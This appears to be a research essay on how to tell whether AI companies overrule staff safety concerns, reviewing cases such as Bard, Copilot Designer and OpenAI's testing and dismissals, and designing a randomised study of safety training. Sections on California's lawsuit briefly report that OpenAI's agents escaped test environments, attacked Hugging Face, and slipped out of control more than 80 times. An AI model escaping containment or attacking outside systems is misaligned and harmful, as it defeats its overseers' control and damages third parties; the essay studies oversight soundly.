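The usual reply is that reversals that hurt a company's business are hard to fake. OpenAI gave up a new product the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson also notes signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models, so the announcement was unlikely to help OpenAI raise money. The company had already accepted a competitive risk in August. Days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures made a slowdown unnecessary, OpenAI paused some of its work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing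 for expected stock market listings at the time.

The reply convincingly rebuts the claim that the decision was pure publicity. A company that wanted attention could have released the model, called it dangerous, and collected the revenue. But OpenAI gave up less than the word "scrapping" suggests, because it kept the base model and released a successor in seven weeks. The lost revenue also doesn't show why OpenAI made the decision. The company may have feared lawsuits, new laws or angry customers at least as much as harm to the public. California did sue it in November over incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments.

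For an evaluator, the company's motives matter less than whether the researchers' findings changed its decision. If executives acted on the findings because they feared a lawsuit, the findings still had an effect. But if political pressure had already persuaded them to hold the model back, they would only have used the findings to explain that decision.

Outsiders with access to internal documents could tell these possibilities apart more easily. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which METR and three other research organisations work inside the company to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. The arrangements cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. If the assessors could also read internal messages from the week before a launch decision, they could check whether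 executives decided before or after seeing the test results.

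## Accounts from whistleblowers and departing staff

Some current and former employees have told reporters, regulators or a court how their company handled concerns about a product. Their accounts are useful evidence of whether a concern reached the decision-maker and whether anyone acted on it, because somebody had already noticed a fault and raised it. But the people giving these accounts have usually failed to persuade their company, and some have lost their jobs.

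### Google's Bard

Google released its chatbot Bard on 21 March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. One employee who tested Bard before its release called it "a pathological liar", and another reported that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February, an employee pleaded in an internal message group for Google not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

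Two employees whose job was to review AI products then submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release, according to The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Two people familiar with the process told the newspaper that Jen Gennai, director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks.

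Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the analysis and added further risks to it. She told Bloomberg that she passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with guardrails and disclaimers.

Both sides agree that Gennai changed the document, but they disagree about whether her changes made the risks look smaller. If she removed the recommendation, the senior leaders may have approved the launch without knowing that two reviewers wanted to stop it. The concern would then have been lost at the third step, before it reached those leaders, and a course that taught them to respect warnings would not have helped. Comparing the two versions of the document would settle most of this.

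Google said it released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates. If so, the reviewers influenced the deployment decision. But employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided, apparently by December 2022, that the public might forgive the faults of new products if the company called them experiments. In that case, Google settled on the label before the reviewers evaluated Bard, and their evaluation could not have led to it.

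The effect of Google's staff training is also unclear. Some of Bard's testers may have taken the company's training on its AI Principles. The testers noticed and raised faults, as such training intends, but they would not have needed it to recognize that the chatbot's flying lessons were dangerous.

### Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, began testing the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in November 2023 and found that harmless prompts could produce harmful pictures. The prompt "car accident", for example, sometimes produced a sexualised image of a woman (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, Associated Press).

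Reports differ on whether this testing was part of Jones's job. Jones told Microsoft's board that he worked on red teaming, according to the TV station WHDH, and GZERO Media describes him as a red-teamer whose task was to test the technology. But according to a summary of CNBC's *Microsoft AI engineer says Copilot Designer creates disturbing images*, he tested the tool in his free time. If so, his findings do not show what Microsoft's planned red-team exercises found, and the company may already have known about the faults.

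Jones first reported the problem to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and to executives in charge of the image generator, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Microsoft advised him to contact OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model the tool used, and he did. In December he published an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, but deleted it after a manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers demanded its removal. On 6 March 2024, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board, asking the company to withdraw the tool until it was safer. Microsoft answered that it appreciated his testing and had recommended that he use its internal reporting channels.

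The Decoder (2024) reported that by 8 March Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts that led to the images. The tool rejected requests for images of teenagers with assault rifles but still produced images of violent car crashes and Disney characters. Microsoft had therefore changed its filters, which is an engineering choice, but had not met Jones's request to withdraw the product.

Jones had raised his concerns inside the company for about three months, and these changes came within two days of his public letters. The publicity probably prompted the changes, or at least brought them forward. Microsoft may have been preparing them anyway, but a planned fix that was equally likely to arrive on any of the roughly 120 days after he began testing would have had less than a 2% chance of arriving in those two days. Microsoft may have used his internal reports to decide which prompts to block,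 but the reports had not been enough by themselves.

### One week of tests for GPT-4o

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported, citing three anonymous sources, that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. Testers fit the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees, and OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

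A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, agreed that the tests took one week and that the timing had been "squeezed", but considered the week sufficient. He said he and the company's leaders had agreed in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and promised more time for future tests.

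The complaint was about the time allowed for testing, so it is unclear whether OpenAI overruled a warning about any particular fault. Many employees expected the model to pass. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* rated three of the four categories of severe risk low and the fourth, persuasion, borderline medium. Another two weeks of tests might not have changed the release. The party is also weak evidence, because OpenAI would have had a launch to celebrate even under the fallback plan.

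Lawyers have since made stronger claims. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing into one week. It appears to quote the same anonymous employee as the newspaper, so treating the article and the lawsuit as independent sources would probably count that employee twice. Florida also sued OpenAI in June 2026, and its attorney general accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings (Fortune, 2026). That accusation can't corroborate the others without evidence of its own.

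A later report casts some doubt on OpenAI's promise of more time. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it devoted to safety testing.

### Testimony in Musk's lawsuit

When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026, former staff testified about the Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. Sworn testimony deserves more weight than an anonymous quotation because a witness can be cross-examined and punished for lying.

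Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman had falsely told her that the legal department did not think a new model needed to go through the board (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, 2026). She then asked the general counsel, Jason Kwon, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (quoted in Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026). An ordinary engineer would probably have believed the chief executive or hesitated to check.

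It is less clear what happened to the model. Tokenfeed, a news summary site, reports that Murati made sure the board reviewed it. But Musk's lawyer Steven Molo claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra. If both accounts are about the same model, they cannot both be right. Neither is strong evidence, since Tokenfeed cites no document and Molo made his claim while questioning a paid expert about hypothetical facts. A decision log would have shown whether and when the review took place.

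Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, described another lapse. Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set a precedent of following its procedures reliably. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she also accepted that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI, though she called this a speculative opinion. These concessions make her account more believable. The deployment shows that a developer's review can fail to stop a release when a partner controls the product.

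Natasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board had doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it. Such a board might never hear about an engineer's concern, even one it would have taken seriously. Several other witnesses disputed Musk's claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*). Both sides chose their witnesses to win a case about OpenAI's charitable mission, so the testimony does not show how often a model's review was skipped.

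### California's lawsuit

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped their test environment in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack.

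Whether OpenAI missed the signs or ignored them matters for evaluating safety training. Better monitoring or a course on recognising the signs might have helped if staff missed them, but the course would have achieved nothing if somebody reported them and a manager ignored the report. California may not know which happened, since it complains that OpenAI has given it mostly public information and redacted messages to outsiders. Internal messages from June and July 2026 could show which happened if the court orders OpenAI to hand them over.

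According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. We cannot calculate a failure rate from this figure without knowing the number of tests. The figure could also rise if OpenAI became better at detecting such incidents.

### An open letter and a resignation

After the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand staff members of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, so that safety work could catch up. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) dates the letter to July. The signatures show that many employees would raise a concern in public, at least as part of a large group. But the signatories wanted the whole industry to slow down and didn't object to a particular release, so we can't trace whether their objection changed a release decision.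 OpenAI paused some training that summer, but the break-in was enough reason to do so even without the letter.

The break-in also contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who gave dire warnings about where the technology was heading. Because the break-in happened at a rival company, the resignation is not evidence that Anthropic overruled anyone.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

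Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the break-in. On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees warning that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). The three believe OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. The table lists the reasons they say the company gave them.

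| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | Spoke too much to outside safety organisations | Never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he received no details |
| Wang | Accessed an executive's email | Had needed access for work and could not get it removed |

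OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns.

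Both accounts could be partly true, since OpenAI may have found real violations that it would have forgiven in quieter employees. The best test would be to compare the researchers with staff who had handled information in the same way but had not criticised the company. The researchers' claim would be much stronger if those staff kept their jobs, and OpenAI's explanation would be more plausible if they were dismissed too. Only OpenAI has those records, and employers often have legal reasons not to discuss individual cases, so its silence about details is weak evidence for either side.

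Balesni also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. The following month, OpenAI named METR as one of the organisations that would assess its safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI has not ended the relationship so far, although the publicity may have made that harder to do.

The public dispute is about how the researchers handled information and worked with outsiders, and does not seem to have involved a specific release. It is therefore poor evidence on whether OpenAI overrules warnings before a launch, but it may well affect whether employees give such warnings in future.

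### How much one fact can prove

To weigh a fact from one of these accounts, an evaluator should compare how likely it would be if the company had overruled a serious concern with how likely it would be otherwise. The fact is strong evidence that the company overruled a concern only if it would be much more likely in the first case.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a company overruled a serious objection before a certain launch, then learns that employees insulted the product in an internal chat. When thousands of people test a product, some of them will nearly always insult it. If the probability of such insults is 95% with an overruled objection and 90% without one, the evaluator's estimate rises only to about 21%.

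Suppose the evaluator instead learns that a manager deleted a recommendation to block the release. If this happens in 30% of launches with an overruled objection and 3% of other launches, it is ten times as likely when an objection was overruled. The odds that one was overruled become 10 to 4, and the probability rises to about 71%.

Those numbers are invented, and an innocent explanation can change them substantially. If Gennai's group routinely removed such recommendations from evaluations of experimental products, the deletion might occur in 20% of ordinary launches, and the belief would rise only to about 27%. An evaluator of the Bard case should therefore find out how the group edited its evaluations of other experimental products.

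Some details in these accounts, such as a fixed launch date, a party, a resignation or a general complaint about company culture, are also common at companies that listen to their reviewers. A dated written objection to a specific release is much better evidence, especially if there is proof that the decision-maker read it and the company then released the product without fixing the fault. The reports on Bard describe a written objection, but it is unclear who read the original version. Jones's case is stronger than the others in one respect, because CNBC reproduced his results in the released product, according to GZERO Media.

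None of this proves that the company made the wrong decision. Executives may overrule an objection because they know about a safeguard the reviewer has not seen, or because the reviewer is mistaken.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

Employees have no reason to call a reporter when their company fixes the problem they raised, so concerns that are handled well rarely become public. Google's earlier chatbot, Meena, is an exception. Three people told The New York Times that Google had judged it too risky to release in 2020. Someone who knew only about Bard, which Google released in 2023, would have a worse impression of how the company treated such concerns, although competition had also become much fiercer by then.

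The number of public cases alone doesn't show how often a company overrules concerns, because it also depends on how many of the overruled concerns staff take outside the company. Suppose staff raise 600 concerns in a year, and three that were overruled become public. If half of the overruled concerns became public, the company overruled six, or 1% of those raised. If 1% became public, it overruled 300, or 50% of those raised.

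For the same reason, the number of accounts is not a sound basis for ranking companies. OpenAI appears in more of these cases than Google or Microsoft, but it also makes the best-known chatbot, and a lawsuit brought its former executives to court.

The accounts are also a biased sample of what goes wrong, because they include only faults that someone noticed. They can easily suggest that engineers notice nearly everything and executives are the whole problem. The people who noticed the faults were often specialists, such as Google's two reviewers, so teaching ordinary engineers to recognise faults would probably not have changed those cases. It might still prevent many others that never become public.

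### Whether dismissals discourage reporting

Accounts from Google staff provide some evidence that the departure of critics has a lasting effect. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led the company's ethical AI team, left against their will in December 2020 and February 2021 after a dispute over its research. More than a dozen current and former employees told Bloomberg this was a turning point. One former researcher called it "a scary time", and by 2023 ethics staff said speaking up had become futile. Yet that same year, Bard's testers bluntly criticised the product in front of thousands of colleagues, so fear had not silenced everyone. Some staff may have kept quiet because they expected speaking up to achieve nothing, and a promise of protection from retaliation would not change that expectation.

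Layoffs can have a similar effect and can also remove the people who do the training. In March 2023, weeks after launching its Bing chatbot, Microsoft laid off the rest of its Ethics and Society team, which had trained product leaders to design and build responsibly, according to The New York Times. Microsoft said hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics.

The dismissals at OpenAI could discourage reporting even if the company had good grounds for them. Some employees who do not know the full reasons will guess that it is dangerous to talk to outside evaluators. It is uncertain whether this has happened, because the main evidence is the dismissed researchers' own account of how their former colleagues feel.

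If a dismissal has made engineers less willing to raise concerns, any count of those concerns would be misleading. In the earlier invented example, engineers noticed 60 of 100 serious faults and raised 30 of them. Suppose that after a dismissal they raise only 30% of the faults they notice. The count falls to 18, and a manager could mistake the drop for a safer product. If a new course had raised the number of faults they notice to 80 in the same period, they would raise 24. That is still fewer than 30, so the count would not show that the course had helped them notice more faults.

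The share of concerns that a company acts on can also mislead. Suppose a company used to act on 9 of 30 concerns, or 30%. Staff then become afraid to speak up and raise only the 18 most serious concerns, and the company acts on 8 of them, or 44%. It appears more responsive, although it has acted on one fewer concern.

Dismissals may also lead employees to take their concerns outside. Internal reports would then fall while accounts in the press increased, even if the products were no more dangerous than before. A company with both named and anonymous reporting could compare the two to see whether fear was reducing internal reports. Both should fall by a similar proportion if faults had become rarer, but named reports should fall much more if people were afraid, unless employees also doubted that the anonymous channel would protect them.

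## A study that could measure the effect inside an AI company

An AI developer could test its safety training by choosing at random which teams take a course first, then comparing their decisions with those of teams still waiting. The developer would need a reliable record of each decision and many decisions to compare. Any developer can keep such a record, but those that build the most capable models make few major releases, so they would have to study smaller decisions.

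### What to measure

The study should measure each step between a fault and a changed release. If it measured only releases and found no effect, the company would not know whether engineers had missed the faults, kept quiet about them or failed to persuade anyone. The outcomes could be:

- faults noticed: the share of known faults that someone on the team finds
- concerns raised: the share of noticed faults that someone reports in writing to a person outside the team
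- engineering choices: tests added, filter thresholds changed and permissions narrowed
- deployment decisions: the share of proposed releases that the company delays, changes, restricts or cancels for safety reasons

The company should name one of these as the main outcome before the study starts. If it tested four independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, a course with no effect would still have a 19% chance of appearing to change at least one of them.

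For a company with many products, the best main outcome is the share of proposed releases that the company changes. The study needs a strict definition of a change. A delay might count only if it lasts more than five working days, and a safeguard only if it alters what the product does, which would exclude a reworded disclaimer. The record should begin with the project plan, so that it includes faults that engineers fix before proposing a release.

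### The decision log

A decision log with these fields would cover what an evaluator needs:

| Field | When to fill it in |
|---|---|
| Planned release date, safeguards and settings | When the project starts, and again when the team proposes the release |
| Team, model version and company rules in force | With the proposal |
| Each fault, who or what found it, and how they recognised it | On the day someone finds it |
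| Each concern in the original wording, and who received it | On the day someone raises it |
| What the decision-maker intends to do | Before reading the concerns |
| Evidence the decision-maker opened | Before the decision |
| Decision, reasons and any remaining objections | On the day of the decision |
| Incidents and later changes | After release, as a separate entry |

The system should lock each entry once it's made. People who know a release went badly tend to remember having doubts about it, and those who approved it may remember having good reasons. An entry written before the release avoids both problems.

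The decision-maker's recorded intention is the log's best evidence of what would have happened without a particular concern. If an executive intends to release on Monday, reads an objection and postpones, the objection probably mattered. But an executive who has written down a plan may be reluctant to abandon it. The company could ask for this entry in a random half of cases and check whether it makes executives less likely to change their plans.

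All teams should use the log for several months before the first course. Writing down reasons may make people more careful, and if only trained teams did it, researchers could not separate that effect from the effect of the training. Logging 1,000 releases at 20 minutes each would take about 330 hours of staff time. Companies that already record key decisions under the EU's Code of Practice would have less to add.

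### Four possible designs

| Design | Main strength | Main cost | Ethical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged introduction across teams | Measures real decisions | Many teams and a year or more | Some teams wait for training |
| Randomised invitation to extra training | Nobody loses the basic course | A much larger sample | Few, if the extra course is truly optional |
| Planted faults in release files | The evaluator knows how many faults there are | Careful supervision | It deceives staff and could endanger users |
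| Written cases before and after training | Quick and cheap | Answers may not match conduct | Few, if managers cannot see individual answers |

#### Staged introduction

A company with 60 product teams might train none of them in the first quarter and 15 in each of the next four. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. The company should draw lots for the order, because managers might otherwise start with the keenest teams or the ones in trouble. *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?* (Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues, 2015) points out that when there are few groups, it also helps to match similar ones before drawing lots. An AI developer could sort its teams by how risky their products are and draw lots within each category.

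The analysis has to account for when each release was made, since most records from untrained teams come from early in the study and most records from trained teams come from late in it. Suppose the course has no effect, but new rules raise the share of changed releases in every team from 20% in the first quarter to 22%, 24%, 26% and 28% in the next four. If every team makes the same number of releases, the average is 22% for untrained teams and 26% for trained ones. A simple comparison would wrongly attribute this difference of four percentage points to the course. Comparing trained and untrained teams within the same quarter would correctly show no effect.

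Hemming and Taljaard (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, warn that staged introduction is still more open to bias than a trial that trains half the groups and leaves the rest untrained throughout. Bias can arise if researchers model the trend over time wrongly, and the risk is greatest with a few dissimilar groups. Product teams are often dissimilar, since one may build agents and another a spelling tool. If a company can let half its teams wait a full year for training, it should choose the simpler trial with an untrained half.

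*Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that delaying an intervention mainly for research is ethical only if there is real doubt about its benefit. The weak results of many existing courses provide plenty of doubt. If a company cannot train everyone at once anyway, drawing lots to decide who goes first does no additional harm. But a team about to give an agent internet access should not wait a year to learn how to do it safely. The company should train such teams immediately and leave them out of the comparison.

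#### Randomised invitation

Here everyone takes the ordinary course, and the company invites a random half of its teams to an extra workshop. Some invited teams will decline, and some uninvited teams may ask to attend. The evaluator compares all invited teams with all uninvited teams, regardless of which ones attended, because teams that accept an invitation may be more careful to begin with.

If 60% of invited teams attend and 10% of the others do, the invitation has raised attendance by 50 points. If invited teams change 25% of their releases and uninvited teams 20%, the estimated effect on teams that attended because of the invitation is

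(25 − 20) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 10 percentage points.

This assumes that the invitation itself has no effect on decisions. A warm letter from the chief executive about the importance of safety might well have an effect, so the invitation should be plain. The estimate also does not apply to teams that would refuse any invitation, which may be the teams that need the workshop most.

#### Planted faults

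An evaluator can plant a fault in the file that a team submits for review, such as a missing test result or a permission that an agent doesn't need, and record who finds it. This avoids the reporting effect because the evaluator knows how many faults they planted.

Medical journals provide a precedent. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which 607 reviewers assessed papers containing nine deliberate major errors and found an average of 2.6. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on academic publishing, reports averages between 2.58 and 3.0, depending on the paper. The reviewers assessed research regularly and still missed about two thirds of the errors. If reviewers at AI companies do no better, there is a lot of room for a course to help.

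But training may not fix this. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that training did not improve their reports, though results varied considerably between trials and the estimate was imprecise. The training ranged from self-study to workshops, mentoring and feedback on earlier reviews.

A planted fault could reach users. To prevent this, the evaluator should put planted faults only in a copy of the paperwork, never in working code, and someone outside the team should keep a list of them and block the release until every one is gone. Staff who expect planted faults may also dismiss a real one as a test, so planted faults have to be rare and staff must treat every fault they find as real until they hear otherwise. The company should tell staff in advance that it plants faults, without saying when, and should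 promise not to use the results in performance reviews.

#### Written cases

For each case, engineers read a two-page description of a product close to release and write down what they would do. They answer one set of cases before the course and another afterwards. A random half should receive the sets in reverse order, because otherwise an easier second set would look like learning. Engineers still waiting for the course should also answer both sets, since people may improve through practice.

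Some of the products should be safe to release. Otherwise, an engineer could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. Answers in the engineer's own words are also more informative than multiple-choice answers, because the options may give away the fault.

Two half-hour sessions for 200 engineers would take 200 hours of their time. Executives could answer the same cases, which would show whether they respond to a warning that engineers consider serious. However, the cases are hypothetical, so nobody would lose a bonus by choosing to delay a product. The cases measure learning and intentions, which the diversity training experiment showed can improve without a change in conduct.

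Written cases are a good first test because they cost little. If trained engineers can't recognise the faults in them, the company can improve the course before it spends a year following releases. If they can, the company should compare real decisions in teams that have had the training and teams still waiting for it, and plant a few faults to check what people notice.

### How many releases the study needs

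Suppose a company changes 20% of its proposed releases and wants to know whether training raises this to 30%. With p₀ as the share without training and p₁ as the share with it, each group needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

releases. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. In this example,

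n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01 ≈ 290.

This treats every release as independent, but releases by one team resemble each other because the same people build them and the same manager oversees them. Statisticians measure this resemblance with a within-team correlation, ρ. With m releases per team, the company must multiply the sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

*Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* confirms that this multiplier suits yes-or-no outcomes if the groups are of equal size. With 20 releases per team and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each group then needs about 570 releases, which takes 29 teams per group and 1,160 releases in all.

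Nobody appears to have published the correlation for AI releases. In health research, it usually lies between 0.01 and 0.05, according to *The effectiveness of a Supported Self-management task-shifting intervention for adult depression*, a trial protocol from Vietnam. *Working conditions of healthcare workers and clients’ satisfaction with care*, a workplace trial, used 0.037, a figure from a study of Italian public servants. A company can estimate its own value from the log it keeps in the months before any training.

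| Assumptions, with an average of 20 releases per team | Releases per group |
|---|---|
| Rise from 20% to 30%, no correlation | 290 |
| Same rise, correlation 0.01 | 345 |
| Same rise, correlation 0.05 | 570 |
| Same rise, correlation 0.10 | 840 |
| Same rise, correlation 0.05, teams of very unequal size | 750 |
| Rise from 20% to 22%, correlation 0.05 | 12,700 |

The figure for unequal teams uses a formula from *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, a plan for a study of stroke patients. The calculation assumes that teams average 20 releases each, with a standard deviation of 16.

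Following the same teams for longer brings diminishing returns. If the correlation between releases from the same team is 0.05, 20 releases from one team carry as much information as about 10 independent releases, and 100 carry as much as about 17. At that correlation, one team can never provide more information than 20 independent releases would. A company that is short of data should therefore include more teams before it extends the study.

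Microsoft reviews nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features a year, so it could detect a rise from 20% to 30% if enough separate teams build them. Detecting a rise to 22% would take about ten years of its reviews. The phishing experiment found an effect of less than two percentage points, so even if a large company found no significant difference, that would not prove its course was useless. A study that randomises invitations needs even more data. If an invitation raises attendance by only 50 percentage points, a 10-point effect shrinks to a 5-point difference between the groups, and the basic sample grows from 290 to about 1,090 releases per group.

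A developer with ten major releases a year would need 116 years to collect 1,160 releases, so it has to study engineering choices instead. For example, it could check whether engineers give agents unnecessary permissions when they set up a test. If this happens in 40% of set-ups and the developer hopes training will lower it to 30%, the formula gives about 350 set-ups per group. With 50 set-ups per team and a correlation of 0.05 between set-ups from the same team, that becomes about 1,220 per group, or 25 teams. A developer with 50 teams that each set up a test every week could finish within a year.

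*Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* advises researchers with small samples or rare outcomes to consider simulating the study on a computer instead of relying on these formulas. The developer would still not know whether its course affects major releases. It could only keep a full log for each major release and examine the releases individually.

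### Rules, staff and models that change during the study

If the evaluator randomly assigns teams to training and compares trained and untrained teams over the same weeks, new rules, managers or models that affect every team equally won't bias the comparison.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harder it is to measure an effect like this without random assignment. The researchers studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Because the request went to everyone on the same date, they could not separate its direct effect from the effects of anything else that changed across the company at the time. They instead used the date each developer began using AI, and compared that developer's output before and after it.

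But developers had chosen those dates themselves, and early users had already been far more productive than their colleagues before they started. Even with records of 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to code), He and colleagues' estimates of the average increase ranged from about 42% in a simple model to about 14% in one that compared users only with developers who had not yet begun. A training study that let teams pick their own dates would face the same uncertainty with far fewer observations.

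Some changes affect only one group. If only the trained teams get a new review checklist, for example, the study measures the combined effect of the course and the checklist. The company can separate the two effects by also assigning the checklist at random, so that some teams get only the course, some only the checklist, some both and some neither. It can also make other changes before the study begins. *Changing diagnostic criteria for gestational diabetes in Sweden* describes a trial designed to align all significant clinical policies before introducing new criteria for diagnosing diabetes in pregnancy.

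Another problem is that a trained engineer may move to an untrained team and teach it. The evaluator should still count each team in the group the lottery assigned it to, and record who moved. Counting teams this way makes the estimated effect somewhat too small, but leaving out the affected teams could bias it in either direction. The log should show which model version each team used, since a team that gets a more capable new model first may also have more reason for concern.

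### Better decisions or only more delay

A rise in changed releases from 20% to 30% could mean that engineers have become better at finding serious faults or that they now object indiscriminately. Outside judges can help distinguish between these explanations. The company gives them a random sample of log entries, including releases that went ahead unchanged. Someone first removes names, dates, any mention of the course and everything that happened after release. Two judges then independently assess whether each release needed a change, given what people could have known at the time.

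Suppose they assess 100 releases per group and conclude that 25 in each needed a change. The training could have produced either of the results on the right:

| | Untrained | Trained, with better judgment | Trained, with more caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases changed | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Justified changes | 14 | 21 | 15 |
| Unnecessary changes | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Releases wrongly left unchanged | 11 | 4 | 10 |

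In the cautious version, the result is roughly what would happen if the teams had picked ten more releases at random and changed them. The main outcome is 30% in both versions, so the company could not tell from that figure alone whether to keep the course. It might still accept some unnecessary changes if a missed fault could do great harm. The log records how many days each change took, which makes the trade-off easier to discuss.

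Trained teams may use the course's vocabulary, which could reveal to the judges who took it, so the judges should record a guess for each release. If they are right much more often than half the time, the clues were not adequately removed. Judges will also disagree about many cases, and the study should report how often. At two hours per release, two judges would need 800 hours in total for 200 releases. Paying for that time would be expensive, but probably cheaper than training thousands of engineers for years in a course that slows them down and has no other effect.

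### Gaming

As in the Japanese bid-rigging study, clean records would not prove good conduct, because teams that know what the study counts can improve their numbers without improving their products. They might propose a release with an obviously weak filter and then strengthen the filter so that the log shows a change. They might also split one release into five, or raise concerns in a private chat to keep them out of the log.

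He and colleagues tested for this kind of behaviour. The company had set a target for the number of pull requests, which developers could have met by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Instead, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. The increase also followed each developer's use of AI more closely than the date of the announcement. The researchers concluded that the developers had not simply gamed the target, although they could not measure how useful the extra code was.

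An evaluator can check for manipulation by comparing the size of releases before and after the course, inspecting a random sample of products against their log entries, and looking for settings that teams weaken shortly before a proposal and restore soon afterward. Above all, the company should not attach bonuses or rankings to the results while the study is running, because that would give teams a strong reason to manipulate them.

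### Who should run the study and what to publish

The department that designed the course should not evaluate it. Outside researchers should hold the list of who was chosen, write the analysis plan before they see any results, and have the right to publish whatever they find. Company staff can maintain the log. A study by He and colleagues used a similar arrangement. The company, which the study did not name, provided anonymised data but took no part in the analysis or writing.

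The largest AI developers have recently begun to let outsiders in, but with more restrictions. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Both had publicly supported the evaluators' editorial independence the month before. The companies also choose their evaluators, which gives the evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with them.

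Under the terms that the evaluator Apollo Research described, outside assessors at OpenAI must tell the company before they have a substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved. An outside critic told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. The current terms would make a training study difficult, because an engineer who has kept quiet about a fault is unlikely to be on the company's list of approved employees.

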